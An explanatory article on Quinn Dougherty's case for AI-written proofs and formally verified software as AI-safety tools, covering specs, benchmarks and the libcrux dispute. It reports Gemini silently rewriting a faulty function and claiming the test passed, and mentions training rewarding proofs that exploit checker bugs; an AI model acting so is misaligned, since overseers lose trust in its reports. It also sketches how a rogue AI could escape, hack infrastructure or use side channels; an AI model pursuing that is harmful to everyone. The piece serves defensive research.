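# Quinn Dougherty on AI-assisted theorem proving and secure program synthesis as tools for AI safety

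## What does a machine-checked proof about a program establish?

Quinn Dougherty is a proof engineer, someone who writes mathematical proofs about software in a form that a computer can check. This work is part of formal verification, the field of proving that a program meets a stated specification. Dougherty argues that AI systems able to write such proofs could make critical software much harder to attack, which would slow down an AI system that tried to seize control from people. Dougherty does not expect these methods to prove that an AI system is itself safe.

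By 2023 Dougherty had spent about four years with proof assistants, programs for writing and checking such proofs, mainly Coq (now Rocq). Dougherty then worked on measuring AI systems. At the Beneficial AI Foundation, Dougherty and Mehta (2025), in *Proving the Coding Interview*, turned job-interview programming puzzles into verification problems for language models. Dougherty later did similar work at Galois, a company that specialises in formal verification, and now works at Forall R&D, which describes itself as a small contractor between the cultures of AI and formal methods. Forall took funding to test whether AI could greatly improve fuzzers, programs that feed software many odd inputs in search of crashes, and Dougherty reports a negative result.

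Dougherty's newsletter has had three names. The first was *Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI*, used up to the edition *July-October 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). In that edition Dougherty asked readers about changing the name, partly because "guarantee" promised too much. The newsletter then became *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* Dougherty narrowed its coverage to AI security in early 2026, in *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods* (2026), because writing on verified code had grown faster than one newsletter could follow. The newsletter took its current name with *Apr-May 2026 AI Security via Formal Methods* (2026).

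### A sorting function and its specification

A function that sorts a list of whole numbers should return 1, 2, 3 when given 3, 1, 2. The sorting code is the implementation. The specification, or spec, is a formula in a fixed logic that defines what the code must do. *FVSpec* (Dougherty, von Hippel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of verification problems, uses a similar function, isort, as its running example.

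A natural first attempt at a spec requires that, for every list xs, isort(xs) is in order, meaning that no number in it comes before a smaller one.

A program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list is useless, but it meets the spec, because the empty list has no numbers and so no number that comes before a smaller one.

A second clause fixes this by requiring isort(xs) to be a rearrangement of xs, with each number appearing as often as it does in xs. The empty-list program now fails on every input except the empty list. For whole numbers, the two clauses together allow exactly one correct output for each input.

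Dougherty has made this mistake in public. The 2025 benchmark, FVAPPS, contains 4,715 puzzles with specs that a language model wrote, and Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CLEVER*, pointed out that such specs can let through trivial programs, such as one that always returns zero. A sample that Dougherty and Mehta print in full shows how easily this happens. A candidate wants every vote at the lowest total cost. Each voter has a price, but will vote for free once enough others have joined. The spec consists of four theorems:

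- the cost is never negative;
- the cost is never more than the sum of all the prices;
- the cost is zero if no voter needs any others to join first;
- the cost is zero for one particular voter who needs no others.

A program that always returns zero satisfies all four. It is still wrong, because if the only voter charges five coins and would otherwise wait for one other person to join, the correct answer is five. Dougherty and Mehta had conceded that their theorems might not cover everything one might want, and Dougherty passed the criticism on to readers in *May-June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025).

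Dougherty distinguishes two ways in which verified software can still fail its users. The spec-implementation gap is the difference between what the spec requires and what the program does. If isort dropped duplicates, returning 1, 2 for the input 2, 1, 2, it would violate the rearrangement clause, and there could be no valid proof that isort meets the spec. A valid proof that a program meets its spec closes this gap.

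The world-spec gap is the difference between what the spec requires and what people need. The empty-list program had no spec-implementation gap. Its only problem was the world-spec gap, which the second clause narrowed but did not close. A clinic that sorts patients by arrival time when it should sort them by urgency can still have a flawless proof that its sorting code is correct. The isort spec also doesn't mention speed, so a version that takes a century on a long list would pass. Dougherty and colleagues met this limit when they translated ordinary software tests into theorems. Their method doesn't model time, so a test that a response takes less than 100 milliseconds has no meaningful counterpart in it.

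ARIA (2026), a British public research funder, says that formal methods provide proof that a system stays within its specification. That claim is about as strong as it should be, because such a proof does not show that the specification is good.

### Why trust the checker?

A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, is software that checks every step of the proofs people write in it. In Lean, the user states a theorem and then writes a script of commands, such as "do induction on this list" or "simplify both sides". Lean expands the script into a complete formal proof, which is often long and close to unreadable. A core program, the kernel, checks that each step follows from the rules of the logic. A user who is stuck can use the keyword "sorry" to leave a hole, a part of the proof still to be written. Benchmarks like FVAPPS consist of files with such holes, which the model under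 test has to fill.

A proof can take weeks of skilled work to find, but checking it is mechanical, and the result does not depend on who found the proof or how. A reader who trusts the kernel and has read the theorem carefully does not need to trust the author, even if the author is careless, dishonest or a language model.

In the *May-June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* edition, Dougherty describes this as a division between untrusted components and a trusted core that includes a proof checker. The example is a form of proof-carrying code, in which whoever delivers a program attaches a proof about it. A large language model on a remote server completes a piece of code and supplies a proof that the result has a chosen safety property, such as not accessing files outside its permitted folder. The user's much weaker machine then checks the proof.

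The kernel is a program and may have bugs. In 2023 Dougherty thought a bug in Coq or a mistake in stating the theorem was more likely than a hardware fault during the check. Dougherty and colleagues call Lean a nearly perfect judge, and they allow for a separate tool to check each proof again. Von Hippel and Dougherty (2026) warn in *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* that a proof may also establish something other than what its reader believes.

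### How a finite proof covers every list

Nobody can test a program on every list of numbers, because there are infinitely many. Dougherty explains that verification still works because of induction, which relies on the way data and programs are built up from smaller pieces.

Every list is either empty, written [], or a number x in front of a shorter list xs, written x :: xs. So to prove that something holds for all lists, it is enough to prove two things: that it holds for [], and that whenever it holds for xs it also holds for x :: xs. Here is a sorting function with the same structure:

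```
isort([])          = []
isort(x :: xs)     = insert(x, isort(xs))

insert(x, [])      = [x]
insert(x, y :: ys) = x :: y :: ys          if x ≤ y
                   = y :: insert(x, ys)    otherwise
```

The function sorts a list by setting the first number aside, sorting the rest, and inserting the first number where it belongs. Given 3, 1, 2, it starts with the list containing only 2, inserts 1 to get 1, 2, and then inserts 3 to get 1, 2, 3.

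The proof starts by showing that using insert to add x to an ordered list gives a list that is still in order and has gained exactly one x. For the empty list, the result is [x], which satisfies the claim. For y :: ys, if x ≤ y, then x goes to the front, and it is no larger than anything after it because y is no larger than anything in ys. Otherwise, y stays in front and x is inserted into ys. By the induction assumption, the result of that insertion is in order, and its members are x and the members of ys, none of them smaller than y. So the whole list is in order.

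We can now prove that isort always returns an ordered rearrangement of its input. The empty list sorts to itself, which is an ordered rearrangement of itself. For a nonempty list x :: xs, suppose isort(xs) is an ordered rearrangement of xs. Inserting x into isort(xs) keeps it in order and adds exactly one x, so the result is an ordered rearrangement of x :: xs. This proof takes a few lines and covers lists of any length.

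This does not work for all software in general, because Rice's theorem rules out any algorithm that could decide a nontrivial question about behaviour for every possible program. Dougherty replies that ordinary code is rarely that hard to analyse. In Dougherty's view, a program that crashes exactly when some famous conjecture in number theory is false is badly written, and colleagues should refuse to merge it.

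This seems mostly right, but hard cases can appear even among simple programs. Thakur and colleagues took 164 short Python exercises and wrote Lean specs for 161 of them. One exercise involves finding numbers that are both prime and in the Fibonacci sequence. Nobody had proved that there are infinitely many such numbers, so nobody could prove that a search for the next one always ends. One way around this is to cap the number of steps, which means verifying a slightly different program.

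### Tests and property-based tests

Most programmers test their programs rather than prove anything about them. A unit test of isort runs it on 3, 1, 2 and checks for 1, 2, 3. The empty-list program fails that test, so even one test can catch an error that a bad spec allows. But a unit test covers only the inputs that someone thought of.

In a property-based test, the programmer states a property and describes the inputs, and a library generates many inputs and checks the property on each. For isort, the two properties would be the two clauses of the spec. The best-known library for Python is Hypothesis, and one of its maintainers says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that about a million developers use it. Dougherty and colleagues treat property-based testing as closely related to formal verification, since engineers write specifications in both. The two methods differ in how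 engineers check that the specification holds.

The difference matters most when someone is deliberately looking for a flaw. Suppose isort misbehaves only when the list begins with one particular 32-bit number. A thousand tests, each with a random first number, have about one chance in 4.3 million of finding the fault. An attacker who has read the code can find it on the first try. The induction above would also expose it, because the step from xs to x :: xs has to work for every x, and it would fail for that number.

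Dougherty's rule of thumb in *July-October 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* is that property-based tests deliver 80% of the value of a proof for 20% of the effort. The figures are not based on measurement, but they are a notable concession from a proof engineer. They suggest that proofs are worth the extra effort mainly where a bug the tests miss would do serious harm.

Engineers also combine proof and testing. Lean's official site describes how Amazon's cloud division verified Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. The engineers wrote a model of Cedar in Lean, proved security properties of the model, and then tested the production code against it. The proof covers the model, but the evidence that the production code matches the model comes from tests.

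### What language models changed

Proofs used to take a lot of work. Thakur and colleagues cite a figure of more than 20 person-years for seL4, a verified operating-system kernel. When Dougherty and Mehta gave a person ten hours on the voting puzzle, the person spent them writing the function and finished none of the proofs.

Language models can now write proofs, so proof writing is no longer a job for specialists alone. Even a model that is usually wrong is useful, because the checker rejects invalid proofs and failed attempts use only computing time. In late 2024 the better of the two models that Dougherty and Mehta tested proved 121 of 406 theorems, some of them trivial, such as the fact that a natural number is not negative. By mid-2026 Dougherty and colleagues found that three newer models solved on average 70% of the easier problems and 49% of the harder ones in a benchmark drawn from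 real software. The two studies used different problems, so their results do not measure a rate of progress.

Models can also help write the theorems through autoformalization, the automatic translation of informal mathematics, requirements or code into a proof assistant's language. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* points to recent successes in mathematics, where AI systems have translated human proofs into Lean and filled in the missing steps. Software is messier than mathematics, and of the 7,413 property-based tests that Dougherty and colleagues collected from public code, their system translated 2,623 into Lean. The kernel can check a proof of the translated theorem, but not whether the theorem matches what the programmer had in mind.

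Put these abilities together and the goal becomes what Dougherty and collaborators call secure program synthesis: the automatic production of a program, a security specification, and a proof that the program meets it. They write it as

P ⊢ (S ⊨ φ)

S is the software. The Greek letter φ (phi) is the specification, for example "no customer can spend the same coin twice". The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies", so S ⊨ φ is the claim that the software satisfies the specification. P is the proof, and ⊢ means "proves". The whole line reads: P proves that S satisfies φ. In the sorting example, S is the code for isort, φ is the pair of clauses about order and rearrangement, and P is the induction. (Notation varies. *AlgoVeri* (2026), another benchmark, has the same three parts but uses S for the specification and C for the code.)

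Security enters the formula only through φ, so somebody has to decide which behaviours φ should forbid. If a machine writes all three parts, it can again meet a weak specification with a useless program: φ can be "the output is in order", S can return [], and P is then one line long. Thakur and colleagues guard against this in their benchmark by hiding a human-written specification and requiring the model to prove that its own specification is equivalent. In 2025 the models they tested completed at most one of the 161 problems from start to finish.

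## Why does Dougherty want proofs for critical software and not for AI models?

In February 2023, Dougherty published a short warning to people working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Many of them hoped to write down what a safe AI must do and prove that a system does it. Dougherty, who had tried and failed to solve alignment four or five times since 2021, called this approach "the trick that never works".

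The main reason was the world-spec gap, which Dougherty expected to do more harm than any bug a proof could catch. If an AI's developers forget to forbid something terrible in their spec, a proof that the AI meets the spec won't protect against it and will give them false confidence.

Dougherty also doubted that anyone could write the right spec. People want an AI to be honest, for instance, but a spec has to be a formula in a language that existing proof tools can handle. Dougherty spent almost a week on whether one could verify that a network had learned particular concepts, as a step towards verifying that it does not deceive. Dougherty concluded that a great effort might yield a language good enough for what researchers understood about the insides of networks in 2020, but that their understanding would probably have moved on by the time the language was ready.

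The rest of the post was about companies, apart from a warning that a proof nobody understands is only evidence. Dougherty thought an AI could threaten extinction only if it came from a company that makes something people want. Such a company needs staff who care about users, and a company devoted to proofs puts them off. If it hires both kinds of people, the proof engineers slow down the product team until investors want the engineers fired. As an example, Dougherty compared the prices of two cryptocurrencies, Ethereum, whose developers moved fast, and Cardano, whose developers used formal verification. It is a poor example, as Dougherty partly admitted in a footnote, because Ethereum came first.

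The complaint that proofs are slow and expensive has weakened the most. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, describes leaving formal methods for software testing after twelve years because proofs did not scale. Donaldson noticed a sharp improvement with the AI models of late 2025, and used AI to finish a sizeable Lean proof without having used Lean before.

An engineer who worked on software for self-driving cars replied to the 2023 post, agreeing that nobody could prove a network with billions of weights safe. But the engineer added that the networks in a car sit inside thousands of ordinary functions, and that engineers can prove useful things about those functions, such as that a module doesn't leak memory or that a fast version gives the same results as a slow reference version. Dougherty agreed and wanted to use every available method on the parts of a system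 that are not learned.

That exchange already contains most of Dougherty's present position. In a 2025 post, Dougherty still denied that anyone could specify human values or prove an AI correct. The new claim was that proofs would help in the software that a hostile AI would have to break.

### Proofs about neural networks

A neural network computes with weights, numbers that the training process adjusts until the outputs are good. No programmer planned them, so a network has nothing like the recursion in isort that a proof by induction could use. One can still try to prove something about a particular network, such as how often it gives the right answer.

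In a 2024 paper usually known as *Compact Proofs*, Jason Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers, the kind of network used in language models. They had trained the transformers to pick the largest number from a short list. The obvious proof is to run the model on every possible list. For lists of four numbers, each with 64 possible values, this takes about 17 million runs, and each extra number in the list multiplies the total by 64. Gross and colleagues shortened the proofs by working out how the network finds the largest number and using that in the argument. The shorter proofs tended to give weaker bounds. They wrote the proofs as numerical calculations in ordinary machine-learning code, not in Lean or Rocq.

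Dougherty regards this as roughly a negative result because the proofs take so much computation. Even for the improved proofs, the computation grew only slightly more slowly than the cube of the model's width, which is how many numbers the model uses to represent each item of its input. If it grew as the full cube, a model 100 times as wide would need a million times as much computation. The task was also unusually easy to specify. "Return the largest number" is a complete spec, and nobody has a comparable one for a chatbot.

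Dougherty called the paper the last chance to verify neural networks soon enough to matter, and now considers the whole approach a nonstarter. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one line of work on toy models, since somebody could still find a more efficient kind of proof. But it fits what a broader group of researchers wrote in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). They said that current methods cannot give strong assurances about how frontier systems behave, and they listed better targets for proof: code that AI writes, the software around a model, and the measures that contain it.

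### Guarantees about the physical world

Dougherty's newsletter took its first name from guaranteed safe AI, a family of proposals by David Dalrymple and others. In these proposals, people write a mathematical model of the world and a safety specification. A verifier then checks that, if the model is accurate, an AI's actions will meet the specification, at least with high probability. Steve Omohundro and Max Tegmark made some of the boldest claims for this approach.

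Andrew Dickson criticized such claims in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. A proof is about symbols, and it applies to the physical world only as far as someone has modelled and measured that world correctly. Proving that a new molecule is harmless to people, for example, would require a far more exact model of the human body than biologists have.

Omohundro replied that engineers can design systems to be provably safe, so they don't have to verify whatever system they are given. This is a good answer to worries about undecidable programs, and it resembles Dougherty's answer to Rice's theorem. It is a weaker answer to doubts about physical guarantees, because a power station's safety also depends on the weather and the people nearby, which engineers can't design. One commenter, an enthusiast for proof-carrying code, thought a proof could show that a program never runs two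 motors in opposite directions at once, but still found the proposals Dickson criticised wildly unrealistic. Another, also responding to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objected that Dickson had treated Dalrymple's approach as the same as Omohundro and Tegmark's.

Dougherty is closer to Dickson on specifications. A powerful AI would find the loopholes in any spec for human values, and Dougherty thinks the same is true of specs for mechanical engineering. Omohundro told Dougherty by email that he would rather try to close the world-spec gap than fully accept defence in depth, which means relying on several imperfect layers of protection. Dougherty accepts defence in depth and leaves the gap open. Unlike Dickson, Dougherty is mainly interested in what proofs can do for AI safety without any physical guarantee.

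This disagreement also explains why the newsletter changed its name in late 2025. Dougherty still liked the original proposal but thought it was very much like science fiction, and saw more to gain from fairly easy, uncontroversial work that nobody would otherwise do.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple launched, has moved in the same direction. ARIA cancelled a planned second round of funding for physical applications such as energy grids and turned to cybersecurity instead. It did so because AI had advanced faster than the programme's founders expected, and they could no longer assume that dangerous models would stay out of public reach.

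### How verified software could slow a takeover

Dougherty's argument for proving critical software correct starts with SSH, the standard way to log in to a remote computer. A researcher who studies how to control untrusted AI systems once told Dougherty, "my survival plan routes through SSH a lot". Suppose engineers prove that an SSH server meets a spec that lets in only users with a valid key. If the spec is right and the proof covers the code that actually runs, an attacker cannot get in by sending a strange message that makes the server violate the spec.

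Proofs of this kind can remove some common flaws. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists memory-safety bugs, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not access, and attributes 70% of all security vulnerabilities to them. It also lists cryptographic flaws and ways to bypass a login check. Engineers can prevent most memory-safety bugs without proofs by using a language such as Rust, so the 70% figure overstates how many vulnerabilities only proofs can prevent.

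The attacker then has to use whatever the proof leaves out. The spec may be wrong, or another program on the same machine may have no proof. The attacker can also use side channels, which are routes of attack through something the spec omits, such as how long the server takes to answer or how the processor handles memory. Dougherty therefore describes formal verification as one slice of "swiss cheese", with holes that other defences have to cover. The system as a whole is not solid even though a single module may be, and Dougherty complains that earlier position papers caused trouble by suggesting otherwise.

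An AI that copies itself out of a company's computers would need money, computing power and influence over physical systems, and it could get much of this by breaking into other people's machines. Making the power grid and other critical systems harder to break into should therefore slow an AI takeover. This is worth paying for anyway, since it also stops ordinary criminals. But a utility that defends itself against criminals will stop spending when the next improvement costs more than the crime it prevents. Dougherty argues that superintelligent AI could justify spending well past that point.

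Dougherty would also use specifications to limit an untrusted AI, running its code only if the AI proves that the code meets them. Dougherty concedes that a sufficiently capable AI could probably still escape through a side channel.

The argument is plausible, but Dougherty doesn't estimate how much time hardening would gain, which depends on the attacker's alternatives. If an AI can bribe an employee or exploit a flaw in a chip almost as easily as it can exploit a bug, removing the bug gains little. ARIA claims less for its own cybersecurity work, saying that a smaller attack surface lets defenders concentrate their resources and makes a successful attack more expensive. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks formal verification ninth in importance on its agenda and describes it as a way to secure substantial parts of a system without eliminating all risk.

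Some evidence supports the earlier steps. Ammann (2026), in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, points to a programme that DARPA, the American defence research agency, ran from 2012 to 2017. Its engineers built verified flight-control software, including some for a helicopter that carries people, and expert attackers could not break it.

### What would hardening cost?

Niplav (2025), in *Patching ~All Security-Relevant Open-Source Software?*, estimated the cost of a related project, using AI to find and fix most vulnerabilities in the open-source software that the internet depends on. Niplav had an AI write a cost model in Squiggle, a language for calculating with uncertain quantities, and then adjusted it. Providers charge for language models by the token, a piece of text usually shorter than a word. Niplav's reference point was Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which cost $0.15 per million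 input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. Niplav expected a model good enough for security work to cost more.

| Niplav's estimate | Cost |
|---|---|
| 5th percentile | about $31 million |
| Median | about $1.9 billion |
| Mean | about $140 billion |
| 95th percentile | about $168 billion |

The top of the range is more than 5,000 times the bottom, so the estimate doesn't give even a rough idea of the project's scale. The mean is over 70 times the median because there is a small chance of a very high cost. This uncertainty matters less than it seems because, as one commenter pointed out, a funder can start with the most important software and stop when the money runs out.

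Niplav thought the figures were too low because they leave out human supervisors, testing, and flaws that arise only when several programs interact. For comparison, Niplav cited the $600,000 Google had once paid for open-source fuzzing and the roughly €340 million a European Union programme had spent on open-source software since 2018. Waiting for AI to get cheaper would not help much, because attackers would get the same models, perhaps within a year.

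Besides the problem of money, the volunteers who maintain much of this software can review only so many patches, especially if attackers are submitting subtly malicious ones at the same time. Other flaws are in the hardware, where a software fix is slow or impossible.

Niplav demanded that anyone who expects AI to prevent a takeover by fixing infrastructure say who will pay. Dougherty admitted to being almost exactly the person Niplav had in mind, and replied in *March April 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Dougherty would add proofs that the patches are correct. Many maintainers distrust code written by AI, so Dougherty would have them help write the spec. They would then need to trust only the spec and the proof checker, however strange the code looked.

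This would help with trust, but maintainers would have to learn to read specs, and somebody would have to pay for the proofs, which Niplav's model does not include. They could be expensive. Donaldson reports that the seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C and about 165,000 lines of proof, or about 19 lines of proof for each line of code.

Dougherty rounded Niplav's median down to about $1 billion and compared it with the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, when a security company's faulty update crashed computers around the world. The outage cost 500 top companies, excluding Microsoft, about $5 billion. Dougherty conceded that the project might not have prevented the outage, and doubted that the project was cost-effective at all, because open-source software was already fairly secure. Curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, had 23 disclosed vulnerabilities in 2023 and 18 in 2024, and attackers can't exploit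 every bug.

Those counts include only the flaws that people had found. AI models have since found many more. Ammann mentions two bugs that had gone unnoticed, one in the Linux kernel since 2003 and one for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for careful auditing. The method was little more than a short script that prompted a model to read each file, look for something exploitable and check that it worked.

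By early 2026 Dougherty thought that attackers had the advantage and that people needed to harden software quickly. Dougherty now compared this task to Y2K, the effort before 2000 to fix programs that stored years as two digits. Dougherty put spending on Y2K at $300–600 billion, an unreliable figure taken from a chatbot's summary of a Forbes article. Dougherty's main point was that ordinary people accepted that the Y2K problem was coming on a known date and decided to deal with it, while there was no such consensus about AI.

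Funding for proofs is still tiny by that standard. Ammann, who now directs ARIA's programme, also hopes for an effort on the scale of Y2K, and in 2026 offered £20 million for AI-assisted formal methods in cybersecurity. That is about a ten-thousandth of the lower Y2K figure and slightly below the bottom of Niplav's range. It can pay for testing how far the methods go, with projects working in eight-week sprints and an independent team attacking the results. Dougherty had told readers about the call before it opened. ARIA has since chosen eight projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

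AI companies have begun to pay for finding and patching bugs. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* pairs its models with security engineers, who check each finding before it reaches a maintainer. OpenAI's partner, Trail of Bits, reports in *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) that the first week's work found hundreds of bugs across 19 projects and led to 64 proposed code changes.

### Is it cheaper to find bugs than to prove them absent?

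The company AISLE used AI to find 12 previously unknown flaws in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. As far as Dougherty could tell, AISLE used no formal methods. This is awkward for Dougherty's case, because OpenSSL is the kind of software that proofs are supposed to protect. A year earlier, Dougherty had been telling people about an AI agent that would find bugs, write patches and prove the patches correct, with OpenSSL as a possible target. Dougherty dropped the project out of dislike for the proof language it used.

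Dougherty welcomed AISLE's result as heroic and wondered whether giving up had been a mistake. In the same edition of the newsletter, Dougherty urged readers to set up a loop in which one AI agent looks for vulnerabilities with standard testing tools and another patches them. Dougherty advised them to work on their own copies of important projects to avoid overwhelming the maintainers with bad code. Even Dougherty recommended this method, which involves no proofs, when speed mattered most.

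Donaldson's career supports the same conclusion. Fuzzing found real bugs in systems with millions of lines of code, and developers fixed them. Proofs are also hard to maintain. When the seL4 team added one feature to the kernel, repairing the proofs took about a person-year. AI should reduce that work, but it has also made bugs easier to find.

Ammann supports patching but thinks it cannot be enough. Better models help attackers and defenders about equally, but an attacker can use a flaw immediately, while a defender has to test a fix and install it on old machines that cannot easily be switched off. Nobody knows how many flaws remain, either. After AISLE found 12 flaws in OpenSSL, there might be none left or another hundred. A proof of memory safety rules out all memory-safety bugs in a program, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

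Proofs are not the only way to reach that point. Prossimo, a project that promotes memory-safe software, reports that AI models find little in a few unusually well-built programs. It credits the technology they use, their testing and their limited scope, as well as verification. For most other projects, Prossimo recommends making AI audits cheaper.

Forall R&D's negative result is weak evidence against the cheaper route. The company tested fuzzers that use AI to keep rewriting their own harness, the code that feeds inputs to the program under test. Dougherty has not yet written up the work, so others cannot judge how good the test was. Even a solid negative result would not be much evidence about models that read source code and reason about it, which is how the script Ammann describes found its bugs.

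Even with AI, the budget for proofs will be limited, so Dougherty wants automated audits to show which components most need them. On the present evidence, the best candidates are small programs that rarely change and that many others depend on. One proof of such a program protects many machines, and engineers seldom have to redo it.

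## Can AI write software whose proofs show that it is secure?

AI systems can now write a working program from a short request, and they are getting good at writing proofs. In 2026 Dougherty and three collaborators argued that these abilities are not yet enough for secure program synthesis. The formula P ⊢ (S ⊨ φ) means that proof P shows that program S meets specification φ. AI can supply the program and, increasingly, the proof, but somebody still has to decide on the specification.

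### Where would the specification come from?

Each program needs its own φ, because a spec describes what one particular program does. "No customer can read another customer's invoice" becomes a formula only after somebody has defined a customer, an invoice and reading for that program. For this reason, Dougherty and collaborators distrust plans for a library of safety properties that engineers could reuse everywhere. They also doubt that it is enough for φ to cover only the obviously dangerous behaviour. They think software has to be correct to be secure, because attackers combine small faults that look harmless individually.

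Researchers in formal methods tend to pick well-defined examples, such as a voting system or a trading platform. A trading platform has to carry out each transaction exactly once and on time, and it relies on little outside software. A chat application like Slack has an interface, a server, a database and connections to payment processors, logging services and AI providers, and what counts as correct behaviour is much less clear. Dougherty and collaborators guess that such programs are a couple of orders of magnitude harder to verify. They add that even a perfectly aligned AI wouldn't settle what the correct behaviour is, since product managers and engineering managers disagree about design even when neither has bad values.

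This is a bigger problem for the hope of proving all software secure than for Dougherty's argument about AI takeover. An SSH server or an encryption library is closer to the voting system than to Slack. But an attacker who can't break the SSH server can still target the chat application on an administrator's laptop.

Even small specs are hard to get right. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to audit a benchmark of 161 short exercises that Thakur and colleagues had published with Lean specs. They found arguably wrong specs in 80 of the exercises, all of which Thakur and colleagues had accepted.

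Dougherty and collaborators propose specification elicitation as the main remedy, which means finding out what users want from a program and stating it formally. An AI agent could infer likely properties from existing code. People could click through a codebase and write down what they expect each part to do. A fuzzer could produce varied behaviours, and users could say which are good and why. The researchers want to build many such tools and see which ones people can use. They also suggest writing a full specification only for the sensitive parts of a program, such as the code that handles credit cards, though they admit that even a badly designed interface can be a security problem.

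Cost is another obstacle. A start-up that may not exist in a year won't pay to prevent a vulnerability that would appear the year after, so the collaborators want specs to make programming faster as well as safer. A spec can serve as documentation, and engineers notice when it no longer matches the code. It can also define exactly what each of several AI agents should build, an idea the collaborators call their pet theory.

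### How can a valid proof mislead?

In January 2026 von Hippel and Dougherty warned programmers that AI-written code can contain mistakes even when it comes with a proof. The theorem may be true for a trivial reason. For example, a proof that a Lean translation of a Python program behaves like the original might depend on assuming that the program always finishes. The proof is nearly useless if that assumption is doubtful.

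The proof may also be about the wrong program. The two once gave a deliberately faulty isort to an early version of Gemini, Google's AI model, and asked for a property-based test of the code. Gemini rewrote isort correctly, ran the test on the new version and reported that the test passed. An AI that verifies a simplified copy of a complicated program makes the same mistake, since the bugs may be in the complicated parts. Engineers usually guard against this by testing the copy against the original, as Amazon's engineers did with Cedar.

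A proof about source code usually assumes that the compiler and the chip behave as expected. In a Rowhammer attack, the attacker accesses some memory cells so often that bits in neighbouring cells flip, which can't happen in ordinary models of memory. Engineers can include the compiler and the chip in the theorem, but it then becomes very long, and people have to review it as carefully as they would have reviewed the code.

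Finally, the proof may rest on axioms that the user would reject, or the checker may have a soundness bug, which lets it accept false statements. Von Hippel and Dougherty take this risk seriously because training can reward an AI for any proof the checker accepts, including one that exploits such a bug.

One commenter replied that proof assistants are still much closer to withstanding an adversary than other systems, and blamed Lean's weaknesses on a lack of effort rather than any fundamental difficulty. The commenter later found that Lean now has a tool called comparator, which checks a submitted proof against a trusted copy of the theorem so that an AI can't pass off a proof of a different theorem.

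Newer work supports the commenter. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) reports soundness defects in three proof checkers and in five solvers, the programs that many verification tools use to settle logical questions automatically. To address this, Philipp has the solver justify each answer with a certificate and accepts the answer only if a small, verified checker approves the certificate. AI agents wrote these checkers and their proofs. Engineers therefore seem able to reduce bugs in checkers with effort.

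### The dispute over libcrux

Libcrux is a cryptographic library from Cryspen (also known as CE Labs). On 5 February 2026 the consultancy Symbolic Software published a list of vulnerabilities in libcrux and related libraries. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) contrasted these vulnerabilities with Cryspen's promise of "the highest level of assurance". In one library, a counter could overflow and return to zero, and the program would then encrypt two messages with a number it must use only once. With one common encryption method, this reuse lets an attacker forge messages.

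Cryspen replied a week later in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026), which explained that the guarantees cover only the verified modules. Cryspen had verified many core modules for the newer algorithms, but not all of libcrux or the system libraries it depends on. Bhargavan traced one bug to fallback code for certain processors and another to an unverified wrapper, and wrote that nobody had found a bug in the verified code.

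Bhargavan also pointed to HACL*, an older library whose code is in Firefox and Linux. Its developers generated 135,000 lines of code from verified sources and added 1,800 lines of unverified supporting code. Over nine years, users found bugs mostly in the supporting code, although the developers twice found mistakes in the specs.

Symbolic Software then searched the part of libcrux that Cryspen described as verified. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* describes three errors, all involving ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on encryption keys that is meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Two were in the spec. One of these was in the spec for a function that expands compressed numbers, which for one setting required the function to turn zero into 832 instead of zero. The third was a lemma, a helper theorem used in a larger proof, which implied that numbers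 as large as 4,095 were never larger than 1.

In both spec errors, the program was right but disagreed with the spec, so no valid proof could have shown that the program met the spec. Nobody noticed because the build system, by default, accepted the relevant proofs without checking them. Cryspen's documentation still listed the modules as verified.

The count later grew to thirteen vulnerabilities in Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (2026), with nine in unverified code and four in specs and proofs. One of the nine caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Symbolic Software complains that Cryspen blocked its account, closed its proposed fixes and then adopted them. According to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post hostile to Cryspen, the company had filed its own security advisories by late March, and Bhargavan conceded that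 "we did not do great with these advisories".

Bhargavan was right that most of the flaws were outside the verified modules. But people install a whole library, and a proof that nobody has run through the checker gives them no assurance. The proofs in libcrux covered too little of the code, and Cryspen wasn't checking some of them. Running every proof after every change would have fixed the second problem. Dougherty and collaborators cite libcrux as a case where the verified properties were too narrow. That isn't quite right, because Cryspen had the ambitious aim of proving that its algorithms gave the right results.

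### How good are the models at proofs?

Dougherty's first benchmark, FVAPPS, is now mainly of historical interest. Dougherty and Mehta had Claude 3.5 Sonnet turn programming puzzles into property-based tests, and then the tests into Lean theorems. Only 1,083 of the samples passed every quality check. In the late-2024 trial, Sonnet proved 30% of the theorems, with up to 50 rounds per theorem, and Gemini 1.5 Pro proved 18%.

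Dougherty then worked on a larger benchmark, described in *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025). It collected 12,504 specs in three languages and tested nine models on writing both the program and the proof, usually with five attempts. At least one model succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. In Dafny and Verus, automatic solvers do much of the reasoning, while in Lean the model has to direct the proof itself. No single model matched these totals, and the best one in Lean, GPT-5, succeeded on 18%. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of the successes by hand, about 9% had specs that were too weak and another 15% had badly translated specs. So in roughly a quarter of the sample, the model had proved something other than what the benchmark's builders intended.

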